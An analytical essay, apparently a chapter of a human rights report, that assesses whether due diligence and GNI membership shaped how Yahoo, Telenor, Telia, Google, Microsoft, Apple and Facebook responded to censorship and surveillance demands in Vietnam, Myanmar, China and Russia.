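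Michael Samway, the Yahoo lawyer who founded its human rights programme, was well placed to know whether it shaped 360plus in Vietnam. He dates the programme to spring 2008, about when 360plus launched, which leaves little time for it to have influenced the product. An earlier assessment is possible, because Yang told Congress in November 2007 that Yahoo was already assessing market-entry plans. When Samway was asked for the programme's greatest success in a December 2013 interview for Samway (2014), in *The Internet, Human Rights, and the Private Sector*, he could have named Vietnam, but he answered that he was "hesitant to declare any successes".

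However, Samway's advice to other companies matches the Vietnamese arrangement almost exactly. In *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, he writes that an assessment should end with ways to reduce the risk, such as putting servers with sensitive data in a country with a stronger rule of law, limiting local employees' access to that data, and limiting their say over content. He also wants the assessment in writing, but accepts that much of it may have to stay confidential, partly to protect local staff from retaliation. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from comparing what Yahoo's assessors advised with what Yahoo did.

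Yahoo's choice could have other explanations. After two hearings in Congress and a lawsuit, it would probably have kept dissidents' email out of reach of the police even without a formal study. Google, which had no Shi Tao case, also stored no personal data on its Vietnamese users in 2009. In April 2012, Viet Tan (2012) listed Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Facebook as companies that had avoided Hanoi's censors by keeping their servers abroad, and called this a "prudent business decision". Facebook had not joined the GNI by the end of 2011, which suggests that a company could make this choice without membership, and perhaps without an assessment. Serving a region from one hub is also often cheaper than building in every country.

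The case is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests. Yahoo's decision protected users and was very different from what it had done in China, but it did not set Yahoo apart from its competitors, and nobody has shown that it changed an earlier plan. Most likely, Yahoo learned from the scandal to consider human rights when deciding where to store data, and its human rights programme made this routine. The routine has lasted, as Yahoo's current policy, *Our Approach*, includes decisions about where to store data among those the company reviews for their effect on human rights.

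### What moving the data changes

A government that wants a user's data can seize the machine that holds it or compel somebody with access to hand it over, but only if the machine or the person is in the country. MacKinnon (2010), in *Testimony of Rebecca MacKinnon*, told a Senate subcommittee that a state usually has jurisdiction over an internet service because some of the company's operations and servers are on its territory. If the servers are in Singapore and the local sales staff have no passwords, officials have to ask the company abroad for the data or ask Singapore's authorities to help. The company can then consider the request, and refuse it, without officers present.

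The state can still punish the company by blocking or slowing its service, or by frightening off its advertisers. This pressure is much better at getting a company to censor posts than to help with surveillance. A company loses little by deleting a post, and the post's author can usually see that it has gone. Handing over a dissident's identity can put the dissident in prison, and if the story gets out, the company may spend years defending what it did.

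Vietnam's later record fits this closely. Between 2015 and 2022 the government asked Facebook for user data 61 times and received some in 18 cases, according to the transparency figures collected by ARTICLE 19. Google received six such requests in eight years. In 2021 and 2022 alone, however, Google received 848 requests to remove a total of 31,626 items, mostly for criticising the government, and it complied with most of them. Legal Initiatives for Vietnam (2024) found the same split. Most of the foreign companies it examined kept sensitive data abroad and complied with very few data requests, but they restricted a good deal of criticism of the government. (The group could not establish where TikTok kept its data.)

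The small number of data requests does not prove that the policy protected people, because police who cannot get data stored abroad may use other methods. Vietnam has capable surveillance of its own, and it is unclear how its police identified users they arrested for anonymous posts. Nguyen Hoang Hai was jailed on a tax charge that did not require data from his Yahoo account.

Moving data to another country still leaves it within reach of other governments. Yahoo's users in Hanoi were still customers of an American company, and in 2008 Yahoo lost a secret court case over US demands for user data. Singapore, where the servers went, also restricts speech, though it has little reason to look for Vietnamese dissidents. How much users gain from such a move depends on how interested the new government is in them.

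Vietnam has also tried to regain access to the data. In 2012, Viet Tan was campaigning against a draft decree that would have forced foreign companies to put servers in the country, and a 2013 decree required social networks to have at least one there. A 2022 decree made the rule conditional. If a foreign company refuses a request to remove content or share data, the government can order it to store its data in Vietnam and open a local branch within 12 months.

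A foreign company may keep its data outside Vietnam for as long as it cooperates, so the government can threaten to take that safeguard away. As of 2024, ARTICLE 19 knew of no case in which the government had used this power, but thought the threat would help it make companies comply with censorship. ARTICLE 19 credits industry lobbying, which stressed the cost to Vietnam's economy, with softening an earlier, stricter draft. Foreign companies had kept their servers out of Vietnam, and the state then wrote laws to bring them in. This sequence gives some support to the GNI's claim that resistance by companies led governments to widen their powers, but there is no evidence that this resistance was the drafters' reason.

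### Features, licences and customers

The other public examples are mostly smaller, and for several of them it's hard to say what role an assessment played.

Google offered search and photo sharing in Vietnam in 2009 but did not provide its blogging service, Blogger, on the Vietnamese domain, even though blogging was popular and Yahoo was offering it. Nicole Wong, Google's deputy general counsel, said the company had tried to enter the country in a way that protected users from their government's censorship. This is arguably a clearer case of human rights concerns shaping a company's decision than Yahoo's servers, although Wong did not mention an assessment either.

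Microsoft's best-documented decision was to give civil society organisations a free licence for the Microsoft software they already had. Russian police had been raiding activist groups and independent media on the pretext that they used pirated copies. Microsoft met some of those affected and took advice from the campaign group Human Rights First before issuing the licence, which removed the pretext. According to the Global Network Initiative's *2011 Annual Report* (2012), authorities afterwards dropped charges and returned seized computers. This is one of the few cases in this field where outsiders can observe an effect on users.

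Microsoft's licence is poor evidence for assessments, though. The company was responding to harm that had already happened, and it announced the licence in September 2010, days after The New York Times reported on the raids and on the help Microsoft's lawyers had given the police. Consultation with the people affected probably improved the remedy, but the newspaper's report is the more obvious reason Microsoft offered one.

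The same report says that Websense, which sold web-filtering software, refused to sell to governments that censored or to internet providers that censored on their behalf, with an exception for pornography. This is close to the most important human rights decision a web-filtering company can make. But the GNI described the policy when it announced that Websense had joined, so the GNI's assessments are unlikely to have led to it.

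There is little evidence beyond these examples. Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), summarised the 2014 report on Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. She writes that Microsoft assesses human rights before deciding whether to include certain features in its platforms in high-risk markets. She doesn't name the features or the markets, so nobody can check whether Microsoft ever left a feature out. The GNI's report on the fourth cycle attributes cases to companies where it can, and otherwise removes the names or merges the details. When a case is anonymised, readers can't ask the company's users whether anything changed, check whether a press scandal came first, or see whether a competitor did the same.

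Insiders are more confident. Samway (2018) says in *Global Network Initiative has contributed to improvements* that the GNI's work led directly to "tangible, if quiet, changes". But the changes he lists are impact assessments, transparency reports, guidelines and staff training, which are all procedures.

### TeliaSonera leaves Central Asia

Deciding to leave a market is clearly more than paperwork. The two best-known departures both involve Nordic phone companies, and neither is a simple success.

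TeliaSonera, a Swedish-Finnish operator partly owned by the Swedish state, had bought stakes in mobile networks across the former Soviet Union. In April 2012 the Swedish television programme *Uppdrag granskning* reported that TeliaSonera's subsidiaries in several of these countries, including Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, gave the security services direct access to their networks. This access left the company with no order to review, narrow or refuse, so the usual procedures for handling government demands could not have helped its customers there.

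That autumn the same programme reported that TeliaSonera had obtained its Uzbek licences through bribery, by paying a shell company linked to Gulnara Karimova, the president's daughter. The chief executive, Lars Nyberg, resigned in February 2013. TeliaSonera also adopted a policy on free expression and helped found a group of telecom companies that worked together on the issue.

In September 2015, TeliaSonera announced that it would leave the region. It sold its businesses in Nepal, Tajikistan, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan one after another. The company, by then renamed Telia, completed its withdrawal with the sale of its Moldovan business in March 2020.

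Human rights due diligence probably deserves little credit for this decision. The surveillance story broke more than three years before Telia decided to sell, and in the interim the company faced criminal investigations in several countries, which it settled in 2017 for $965 million. Telia also had trouble getting its profits out of the region and wanted to concentrate on its Nordic and Baltic markets. It commissioned human rights assessments of the region from the consultancy BSR, but only around the time it decided to sell, and they dealt mainly with how to leave. Telia should have assessed whether a phone company could operate decently in Uzbekistan before buying the network there.

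The outcome looks even worse because Telia sold its networks in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan to the state or to state-controlled companies. The governments whose surveillance had caused the scandal ended up controlling the networks. Telia's own record still improved. It satisfied the GNI's board in the fourth cycle, which reviewed its conduct from October 2019 onwards, when it had only its Moldovan business left to sell.

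### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, did much of what TeliaSonera had not done. It won a licence in Myanmar in June 2013, when the country was opening up after decades of military rule. Before launching service there in September 2014, it assessed the human rights risks, from surveillance to working conditions on its tower sites, and discussed them in public with local groups.

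The legal risk was visible too. Myanmar passed its telecommunications law in October 2013, between the award of the licence and the launch. As ARTICLE 19 describes it, the law let the government suspend services, intercept communications or temporarily take over equipment in an emergency, without clearly defining one. Telenor went ahead, as did almost everyone else who was hoping for reform. For several years the bet looked good. Millions of people got cheap phones and internet access, and Telenor was more open than its competitors about what officials asked of it. (Facebook, whose service many of the new users joined, commissioned its assessment of Myanmar only after the worst violence of 2017.)

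Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Within two weeks it had suspended legal protections against interception without a warrant, and it later arrested thousands of people for what they said. In July, Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor later explained that the authorities were pressing it to activate interception equipment on its network, which would have violated European sanctions and its own principles.

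The junta wanted a local majority owner, so it did not let the sale go through as planned. In March 2022 the business passed to a venture led by Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar company with ties to the military. The new owners received the network and the records of about 18 million customers.

SOMO, a Dutch research group, had already filed a complaint in July 2021 on behalf of 474 Myanmar civil society organisations. It went to Norway's national contact point, which handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The groups argued that Telenor had failed to look properly into how the sale would affect its customers, to consult them, or to reduce the danger. The contact point accepted the case and mediation followed, but such offices can only mediate and issue findings, not award damages or undo a sale.

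In October 2025, Myanmar activists gave Telenor notice that they would seek damages in a Norwegian court. Their claim covers the months before Telenor sold its Myanmar business, when it was handing over customers' data on the military's orders. The affected customers include Phyo Zeya Thaw, a hip-hop artist and former member of parliament, whom the junta executed in July 2022. Telenor has said that defying the orders would have put its employees in serious danger, which was surely true in Myanmar in 2021. Yahoo's lawyers had said much the same about defying Beijing.

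The period that the GNI reviewed in its fourth cycle included the coup, many of those orders and the agreement to sell, and Telenor satisfied the board.

### Does leaving protect users?

The case for Telenor's exit is that it could not stay without breaking its commitments. Once the army insisted on live interception, the company had to either switch on the equipment or refuse and leave its local staff to face the soldiers. Staying would also have meant continuing to pay fees and taxes to the junta and lending it some respectability. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that can no longer influence a partner doing serious harm should consider ending the relationship.

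They also tell it to consider the harm of ending the relationship, and on this point Telenor's critics have the stronger argument. The customers could not leave with the company. Their call records and the equipment stayed behind, and the new owner had fewer reasons to resist the junta. For a person whose old calls could identify a protest organiser, the sale may have been the most dangerous thing Telenor did. Some of the harm was foreseeable in July 2021, because anyone could have expected the junta to care who owned a national phone network.

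It is harder to say what Telenor should have done instead. Destroying the records might have protected customers, but it might also have sent employees to prison. A contract with a Lebanese investor could have limited disclosure to third parties, which Hickok notes is critical when one company acquires another, but it would not have bound the Myanmar army. Telenor could also have kept the company and refused to activate the equipment, leaving the junta to take the network by force. That would have delayed the junta and kept Telenor from being a party to the transfer, but its staff might have suffered terribly.

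The effect of a company's exit depends partly on how much access the state already has. Security services could already listen directly to TeliaSonera's networks, so a change of owner removed relatively little protection. In Myanmar, by Telenor's account, interception was not yet running, and the company was one of the few obstacles to it. Telenor's exit was therefore easier to justify on principle than TeliaSonera's, but worse for its customers.

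The effect of leaving also depends on the product. When Google withdrew its censored search engine from mainland China, and LinkedIn later closed its service there, neither left a working network for the state to take over. A web company with its servers abroad can switch off a service and keep or delete the data, but a phone company has to sell its masts to someone, and the government decides who may buy them.

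### Why timing matters so much

Samway said in his 2013 interview that a company with local operations has to follow local law, and that employees who disobey may go to prison. He therefore wanted the research done before a company decides whether to open an office. MacKinnon asked for the same in 2010, when she told senators that companies should weigh human rights risks in decisions on market entry and product development, as they already weigh environmental risks.

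Yahoo's decision about where to put its servers and Google's decision not to offer its blog service both support this. A company that has not yet opened a data centre in Vietnam can choose the safer design without anyone's permission, though its service may be slightly slower or it may lose some users. Moving the data later would disrupt a running business, and a government used to having the data there would see it happen. Microsoft's licence is the exception on timing, since it came after the raids. But Microsoft also needed no one's permission, because it owned the software and could change the terms without asking the Russian police.

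Telenor's early start did not protect it, because its product was a national phone network, which could not be moved to Singapore. Telenor could still have used an assessment before entry to examine what would happen if the army returned to power, how long it had to keep call records, and who would be allowed to buy them. It could have bargained over these issues in 2013, when Myanmar badly wanted foreign operators, but by July 2021 the records were part of what it was selling.

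## Did due diligence limit what companies did for China's censors?

China is the best place to test whether GNI membership makes a difference, because several large American companies have faced the same government there. Google, Microsoft and Facebook dealt with it, or tried to, while they were members, and Apple dealt with it without being a member.

The GNI's methods are poorly suited to China's rules. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, explained in *Missing Links* (2023) that the government bans broad categories of content, such as anything that damages the reputation of the state, and leaves companies to decide what falls under them. Each company generally draws up its own blocklist, and officials can fine it or revoke its licence if they think it controls content too loosely. The GNI's Guidelines advise companies to ask for orders in writing and read them narrowly,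 but a company that compiles its own blocklist often receives no order.

### Google leaves, and almost returns

Google opened a censored Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006, more than two years before the GNI existed. It left out results that Chinese rules prohibited but told users when it had done so. It also declined to offer Gmail or its blogging service from inside China, because it did not want to hold personal data there that the police could demand. Shi Tao had gone to prison nine months before the launch. Google had evidently considered who might be harmed, whether or not it called this an assessment.

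On 12 January 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China. Its reasons were that hackers in China had broken into its systems and that the government had spent the past year tightening its limits on online speech. Google believed the hackers mainly wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. That March, it began sending mainland users to its uncensored search engine in Hong Kong. China later blocked Google's main services.

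The hack, an attack on Google itself, is a more obvious trigger for Google's decision to leave than due diligence. Google had already censored its results for four years without leaving. Its explanation does sound like due diligence, since it had reviewed its position after conditions changed, and by then it belonged to the GNI, but the GNI had not yet assessed any company. Microsoft had made the same commitments as Google, but Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, suggested that Google was overreacting, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026).

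In 2017, about seven years after Google stopped censoring its search results in China, a small group inside the company began building a censored search app for the country, code-named Dragonfly. The Intercept, an American news site, revealed the project in August 2018. It later reported that a prototype linked people's searches to their phone numbers, which would have made it easy for the police to find out who had searched for what.

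The Intercept, citing people who had worked on the plan, also described Google's internal review of it. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on privacy, warned that users could face questioning or detention for their searches. By this account, the executives in charge then kept security and privacy staff out of important meetings and tried to sideline the privacy review. Google denied cutting the process short, saying it had consulted many privacy and security engineers and that nothing could launch without a final review. Even by Google's account, the decisive check would have come after the company had designed and built the product. Human rights groups outside Google, including some fellow members of the GNI, learned of Dragonfly from the press.

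After the news of Dragonfly broke, about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying that they lacked the information to make ethical choices about their work, and several people resigned. Politicians in Washington also attacked the project. ARTICLE 19 attributes its end to this public backlash, but The Intercept's reporting suggests that an objection from Google's privacy staff also contributed. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches that people in China made on a website Google owned there. The privacy staff had not known this and objected that the data had not gone through the usual review, and the engineers lost access to it. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

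An internal review probably helped stop Dragonfly, but only after the reviewers learned about the project from a leak. The app might never have launched anyway, since Google still needed Beijing's approval. The GNI's board assessed Google in 2018/19, when Dragonfly was already notorious, and found in the company's favour.

### What Bing hides

Microsoft has censored Bing in China since 2009. Its stated rules for censorship are close to the GNI's. Bing's policy, as The Next Web quoted it, requires proof of the law and of the agency's authority, as well as an official request, before the company removes a result. In 2014, a Microsoft spokesperson said that Bing generally removed results "as narrowly as possible".

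The spokesperson was responding to GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, which had tested more than 30,000 search terms. GreatFire found 139 terms for which Bing showed no results and 329 websites that Bing never showed to users in China, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New research claims that Microsoft's Bing censors heavily within China*. GreatFire concluded that Bing censored more than Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine.

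Citizen Lab returned to the question with a better method, which could distinguish censorship from a lack of matching pages. It asked Bing for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or a test phrase. Such pages certainly exist, so if Bing returned nothing, the phrase must have triggered a block. A similar test detected what Citizen Lab calls soft censorship, in which a sensitive search returns results only from approved websites. Citizen Lab's software then shortened the phrase, retesting it each time, until it found the exact words that triggered the censorship.

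In October 2022, Citizen Lab tested the names of 18,863 well-known people on eight Chinese search platforms. Among the web search engines, Sogou restricted 282 names, Baidu 219 and Bing 189. In February 2023, it tested 505,903 keywords from blocklists that researchers had found in other Chinese products. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's were often much broader. For example, Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character 习, Xi Jinping's surname, many of them for puns and insults, while Bing had a single rule that restricted every search containing the character.

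To compare the rules' effects, Citizen Lab estimated how many web pages each one covered, using page counts from the Canadian version of Bing. Overall, Sogou censored the most, and Bing censored slightly less than Baidu. But Bing censored more than Baidu on politics and religion, while Baidu was stricter about pornography, illicit goods and other crime. Bing's list of approved websites was also shorter on average than Baidu's. For 83 names that all three engines restricted, Citizen Lab checked which of 326 websites could still appear. Bing allowed the same 92 sites for every name, most of them state-approved news sites. Baidu mostly used one of two lists, one with 70 sites and the other with 301.

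The ranking depends partly on the measure used, since Bing restricted fewer names than Baidu did. Page counts are also a crude guide to what people search for. Bing restricted searches containing 习, the president's surname, and because that character also appears in the ordinary Chinese words for "study" and "habit", this one rule could account for much of Bing's political score. Citizen Lab noticed that neighbouring characters sometimes affected whether Bing applied a rule, which its model could not capture. Even so, a rule that restricts every search containing the president's surname, including searches for an actress called Xi Xue, is neither narrow nor proportionate.

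Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet fully analysed the findings and would contact Citizen Lab. A year later, researchers found much the same in translation software. They identified 11,634 censorship rules across five services available in China, and only Alibaba's gave users any notice of omissions, according to a summary by Lantern. Bing's translator returned nothing if a text mentioned Xi, Rest of World reported, and it censored more than Baidu's or Tencent's.

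Microsoft has satisfied the GNI's board in every cycle. This is compatible with Citizen Lab's findings, because the board judges a company's effort and Citizen Lab ran its search tests a year or more after the period that the fourth cycle covered. A company can handle official orders carefully and still run a blocklist full of words that no official sent it. Baidu is a useful baseline because it operates under the same laws, and its own human rights policy promises free speech only in accordance with national law. If due diligence had limited Microsoft's censorship, Bing should have been milder than Baidu on politics, but by Citizen Lab's measure it was harsher. Bing might conceivably have been harsher still without the GNI, though there is no sign of that.

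It is unclear why an American company would censor more than a Chinese one. Microsoft may use broad rules because they take little work to maintain and Bing had only 6.7 percent of web users in China in March 2022. It may also fear the consequences of a mistake more than Baidu does.

### Censorship that crossed the border

Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) showed that some of Bing's restrictions have reached people outside China. The study tested autosuggestions, the searches Bing proposes as a person types. In December 2021, Citizen Lab typed in the names of about 105,000 people with popular Wikipedia pages, each in three slightly different ways. It counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it even though Bing users had searched for it at least 35 times in six months.

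With Bing set to English and the United States, 32 names in Chinese characters failed this test, and 30 of them belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China. Among 120 randomly sampled names that passed, only 11 belonged to such people. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The evidence for names in the Latin alphabet was weaker, because most of the missing ones were linked to pornography or contained a word like "Dick". But among names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, all eight missing ones were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 others sampled. The missing suggestions also affected the Windows search box and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that uses Bing's suggestions.

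Citizen Lab doubted that Microsoft was doing this to please Beijing, since the list of missing names kept changing and there was no known evidence of a deal. It thought an accident was more likely, perhaps because Bing's American suggestions drew partly on data from China or because much of the development team worked there. Microsoft replied that it had found and fixed a misconfiguration. The day after that reply, Citizen Lab tested every calendar date with American settings and found that Bing suggested all of them except "june fourth", the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

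It was at least the third such episode. In 2014, Microsoft blamed a system error when searches in simplified Chinese from the United States returned sanitised results. In June 2021, it blamed "accidental human error" after Bing stopped showing pictures of "tank man", the protester who stood in front of tanks in 1989. Outsiders noticed the problem each time. Once Microsoft knew that its Chinese filter had affected searches outside China, it could have run tests like Citizen Lab's itself.

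### LinkedIn's blocked profiles

LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016, entered China in 2014 by agreeing to censor and giving two local firms a stake in its Chinese business. The GNI declared it compliant in July 2016. By 2021 it was the only major Western social network left in the country, and officials were pressing it to censor more.

In September 2021, LinkedIn notified several American journalists who wrote about China that it had blocked their profiles there because of prohibited content. It offered to review the block if they edited the offending passage. This was quite good procedure by the GNI's standards, since LinkedIn told the people affected and kept their profiles visible outside China, but it also meant that an American company was inviting reporters to remove lines about their work to suit the Chinese government.

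The notices drew angry letters from members of Congress. In October, LinkedIn announced that it would close the Chinese version of its network, citing a "challenging operating environment". It replaced the network with a jobs app that had no social feed, then closed the app in 2023. ARTICLE 19 notes that in exits like this one it is not always clear how much human rights mattered compared with business. LinkedIn was then facing more pressure from Beijing and more criticism in the United States.

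### Apple complies from outside the GNI

Apple has never joined the GNI or been assessed by it. It also has far more at stake in China than Google or Microsoft. It assembles most of its products there, and in the first quarter of 2023 it earned almost $24 billion from Chinese sales, slightly less than from all of Europe.

From 2018 to 2020, Apple approved 91 percent of the Chinese government's requests to remove apps and took down 1,217, according to company figures analyzed by The New York Times and cited by ARTICLE 19. In all other countries combined, it approved 40 percent and removed 253. The true number for China may be much higher. The Times counted about 55,000 apps that had disappeared from the Chinese store since 2017, most of which were still available elsewhere. Apple replied that many developers had withdrawn their apps themselves. But a former head of the App Store said that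 Apple's lawyers in China gave staff a list of forbidden topics and that the company then removed apps about them without being asked, so a count of government requests would not include those removals.

Apple sometimes resisted. In 2016, China began to require licences for online games, and the Android app stores run by Chinese companies enforced the rule. Apple found loopholes and kept unlicensed games available until 2020. When China extended licensing to all apps in 2023, Apple's staff objected in several meetings with officials before the company complied.

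Apple also gave way on user data. In 2017, it announced that it would store its Chinese customers' iCloud data, including photos and backups, on servers in China. Apple first said it would keep control of the encryption keys, but later acknowledged that the keys would be in China too. American law bars American companies from handing such data to Chinese police, so Apple transferred legal ownership of it to a Chinese company, Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, and the authorities now send their requests there. As with Yahoo's sale to Alibaba, the transfer shifted legal responsibility without making users safer. In the first half of 2022, the authorities made 1,481 requests covering 167,854 devices and accounts, and Apple reported that they received data in 95 percent of cases. The totals do not separate requests about stolen phones from requests about dissidents' accounts.

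Apple's human rights policy resulted more from shareholder pressure than from any assessment. In February 2020, a shareholder proposal for more openness about China's demands won 40 percent of the vote, a high share for a motion that management opposed. Apple published the policy later that year. Under the policy, Apple obeys national law where it conflicts with human rights standards, while "seeking to respect" human rights. This closely follows the UN Guiding Principles, and Apple could adopt it without changing anything it was doing in China.

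Apple continued to remove apps from its Chinese store. In April 2024, it removed WhatsApp and Threads after the internet regulator ordered it to on national security grounds. In November 2025, it removed two popular gay dating apps, Blued and Finka, on the regulator's orders, and said that it follows the law wherever it operates. AsiaOne reports that by the end of 2026, Apple plans to make most iPhones for the American market in India. That would reduce its dependence on Chinese factories, but Apple would still need permission to sell phones and run an app store in China.

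### Facebook's plans

China has blocked Facebook since 2009, so Facebook, which joined the GNI in 2013, had no Chinese service to censor. But in November 2016, four months after the GNI declared the company compliant, The New York Times reported that Facebook had built software to keep posts out of people's feeds in particular places, to help it get back into China.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, went much further in her memoir *Careless People* (2025) and in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that April. She alleged that the company had developed censorship tools in consultation with Chinese officials, had considered appointing a "chief editor" who could remove content or switch off the service during unrest, and had been willing to store Chinese users' data in China. Meta, Facebook's parent company, described her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled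 with false claims". It said its past interest in China was no secret and that it had dropped the idea by 2019.

Both sides agree that Facebook explored a Chinese service and never launched it. They disagree about how much Facebook offered, and nobody has settled this in public. As with Dragonfly, the GNI's process was unlikely to catch such a plan, because a company probably wouldn't agree to include a secret, unlaunched product among its cases.

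### Is a limited service better than none?

Nearly all these companies have defended themselves with some version of the argument that a censored service is better than none. Google said in 2006 that filtering results harmed its mission less than offering the Chinese no search engine. Bing's policy likewise presents compliance as the condition for offering search in a country. A related claim is that a Western company will resist more than a local one and so leave users somewhat freer.

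Apple provides the best evidence for this. For years its store let people in China download Instagram, YouTube and WhatsApp, which they could use through a VPN, a tool for getting around the state's blocks. Apple also did not enforce the licensing rule for games until about four years after its Chinese-run competitors did. Chinese users would have lost these benefits sooner if Apple had left. But the benefits shrank as Apple began removing VPN apps in 2017 and took down WhatsApp by 2024, and its Chinese users' data stayed on servers in China.

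The argument is much weaker for Bing, because people looking for political or religious information were probably better off with Baidu. Citizen Lab also points out that search engines can censor in ways the government's own firewall cannot. Since most websites now encrypt their traffic, the firewall usually has to block a whole site or none of it, and users see an error when a site is blocked. A search engine can hide a site for one sensitive query and show it for other queries, so users never learn what they have missed. Google.cn had at least notified users that something was missing.

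If Microsoft withdrew Bing from China, Baidu and Sogou would probably still censor searches, so its departure would free nobody. Many people there also seem to find Bing useful, perhaps for subjects that censors don't care about, since by one count it was China's most popular search engine in 2023. Microsoft could use these points to defend offering search on harmless topics, but they don't justify filtering political content more strictly than the local competitor does, or the filtering Bing applied to Americans' search suggestions.

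When Google left China, it stopped taking part in the censorship, but the censorship did not ease. Once China had blocked its services, mainland users without a VPN lost access to Google altogether.

### What explains the differences?

GNI membership explains very little of what companies did. Two founding members made opposite decisions in 2010, and members later blocked journalists' profiles and planned new censored products. The best evidence that membership helped may be Skype, the calling and messaging service that Microsoft bought in 2011. Its Chinese version censored and monitored messages through a local partner until Microsoft ended the arrangement in 2013. It is not publicly known whether an assessment played any part in that decision. Non-members, such as Apple, behaved no better. In 2020, before it joined the GNI, Zoom worked with the Chinese government to close the accounts of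 users in the United States who had held meetings about Tiananmen.

The hack clearly mattered to Google in 2010. But Google said the same attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies, and hardly any of them left China as Google did. So the hack may explain when Google left better than why it left.

Staff protest mattered in 2018 because Google's Dragonfly was unfinished and depended on engineers in California who could refuse to work on it or quit. Bing had been running for years by then, and much of its development team was in China, where protesting against censorship is dangerous. Staff also can't protest a project they don't know about, and Google's employees had worked beside Dragonfly for more than a year before they learned of it.

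Dependence on China fits the whole set of cases best, as long as it includes more than revenue. Apple had the most to lose and conceded the most. Microsoft earned only 1.5 percent of its revenue there, according to a figure it gave in 2024, but it depended on China in other ways. Some of its executives proposed leaving in 2023, AsiaOne reports, because they saw too much geopolitical risk for too little return. Microsoft stayed because it had a profitable business serving Chinese companies abroad, such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and because it wanted access to Chinese engineers. This account doesn't mention human rights as a reason for leaving or for staying. Google had much less to protect in 2010 beyond a search engine that trailed Baidu. Seven years later the size of the market tempted it to return, as it had tempted Facebook.

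Five or six companies are too few to prove this, and a company's dependence on China is partly its own choice. Apple chose to build its supply chain there, so it entered every later negotiation already dependent on the country. In 2006, before it had anything in China to lose, Google decided to keep email and blogs out of the country, which was the clearest limit any of these companies set on human rights grounds.

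## What happened when governments threatened staff, network access or the right to operate?

In China, companies mostly knew the terms before they entered. Vietnam, Russia, India and Turkey let American platforms become popular first, then pressured them by slowing the network, threatening employees or raising the prospect of a ban. In several of these cases, the company at first resisted the government's demands but gave way once the consequences of resisting became much more serious.

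### Facebook in Vietnam

Early in 2020, Vietnam's telecom operators, most of them owned or tightly controlled by the state, took Facebook's local cache servers offline. These servers hold temporary copies of content close to the people who want it. Without them, traffic had to travel over international cables to servers abroad, which made Facebook so slow that at times people could not use it, slowed WhatsApp and Instagram, and began to slow Vietnam's internet in general (Human Rights Watch, 2020). State media blamed the slowdown on maintenance of an undersea cable.

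That April, Reuters' *Facebook agreed to censor posts after Vietnam slowed traffic, say sources* (2020) gave the real reason, citing two people at the company. The servers were down for about seven weeks and came back after Facebook promised to restrict many more "anti-state" posts. One of the two people said Facebook would still not accept every request. Facebook confirmed that it had complied and said it did so to keep its services "available and usable" for millions of Vietnamese.

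Keeping personal data abroad, as Yahoo had done in Vietnam, does not protect a company against this tactic. The government has also targeted advertising revenue. According to ARTICLE 19, the information ministry said in 2019 that it had written to 100 brands to warn them against advertising beside anti-state videos on YouTube.

Between January 2020 and June 2022, Facebook removed 6,039 posts, pages, groups and profiles at the government's request, about 200 a month. The government put the company's compliance at 90 percent in 2020 and described a change from relative "caution" to "near-guaranteed compliance". Officials have an interest in making Facebook look obedient, but the company itself lists opposition to the Communist Party among its reasons for removal. In 2023, two former employees told The Washington Post that Facebook kept a private list of party officials whom users should not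 criticise. The company did not answer the newspaper's questions about the list.

Facebook was taking in nearly $1 billion a year from Vietnam. When Amnesty International challenged it over the agreement, the company cited Guiding Principle 23, which covers conflicts between local law and human rights. ARTICLE 19 found that Facebook had not clearly shown that it was respecting rights as far as it could.

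An assessment of Vietnam could have predicted the slowdown, because it was well known who owned the telecom operators. Facebook could have decided in advance which kinds of post it would never remove and how many weeks of slow service it would tolerate. It could also have told users straight away why the site was slow, which would have made the tactic more embarrassing for the government. There was no public sign that Facebook had such a plan. The GNI's fourth assessment cycle covered all seven weeks of the slowdown, and the GNI's board found in Facebook's favour.

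### The voting app in Russia

Russia held parliamentary elections over three days in September 2021. The team of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader, had an app that told supporters which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. On 19 August, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, ordered Apple and Google to disable it. Both ignored the order for four weeks, and on 16 September the regulator threatened them with large fines, according to Meduza (2021). The same day, the head of a parliamentary committee said the companies' staff could face criminal charges, as Fortune (2021) reported. On 17 September, as voting began, Apple and Google removed the app from their Russian stores.

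The Washington Post later reported, in an account summarised by the Washington think tank CEPA, that agents of the FSB, Russia's security service, had gone to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow. They threatened the executive with prison unless the app came down within 24 hours. Google moved the executive to a hotel, but the agents came to the room and repeated the threat. The app was gone within hours. A source told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by RFE/RL, that Apple's staff had faced "bullying tactics and threats of arrest".

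Few people would say that Google should have let its executive go to prison, and its decision was probably also right under the UN Guiding Principles' test of severity. Google was supposed to respect the executive's rights as well as its users' rights. Losing a voting app harmed each user much less than prison would have harmed the executive, though the loss was just as irreversible once the polls closed.

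Google could have acted earlier. It knew the election date and did not intend to obey the order, so it had four weeks to get its most exposed employees out of Russia or decide that it could not protect them. Moving someone to a hotel in the same city looks improvised. Leaving would have been hard for employees with families in Moscow, and the state could have threatened someone more junior instead. But a company that cannot protect its staff should know this before it refuses an order, because it will give in the first time officials visit them.

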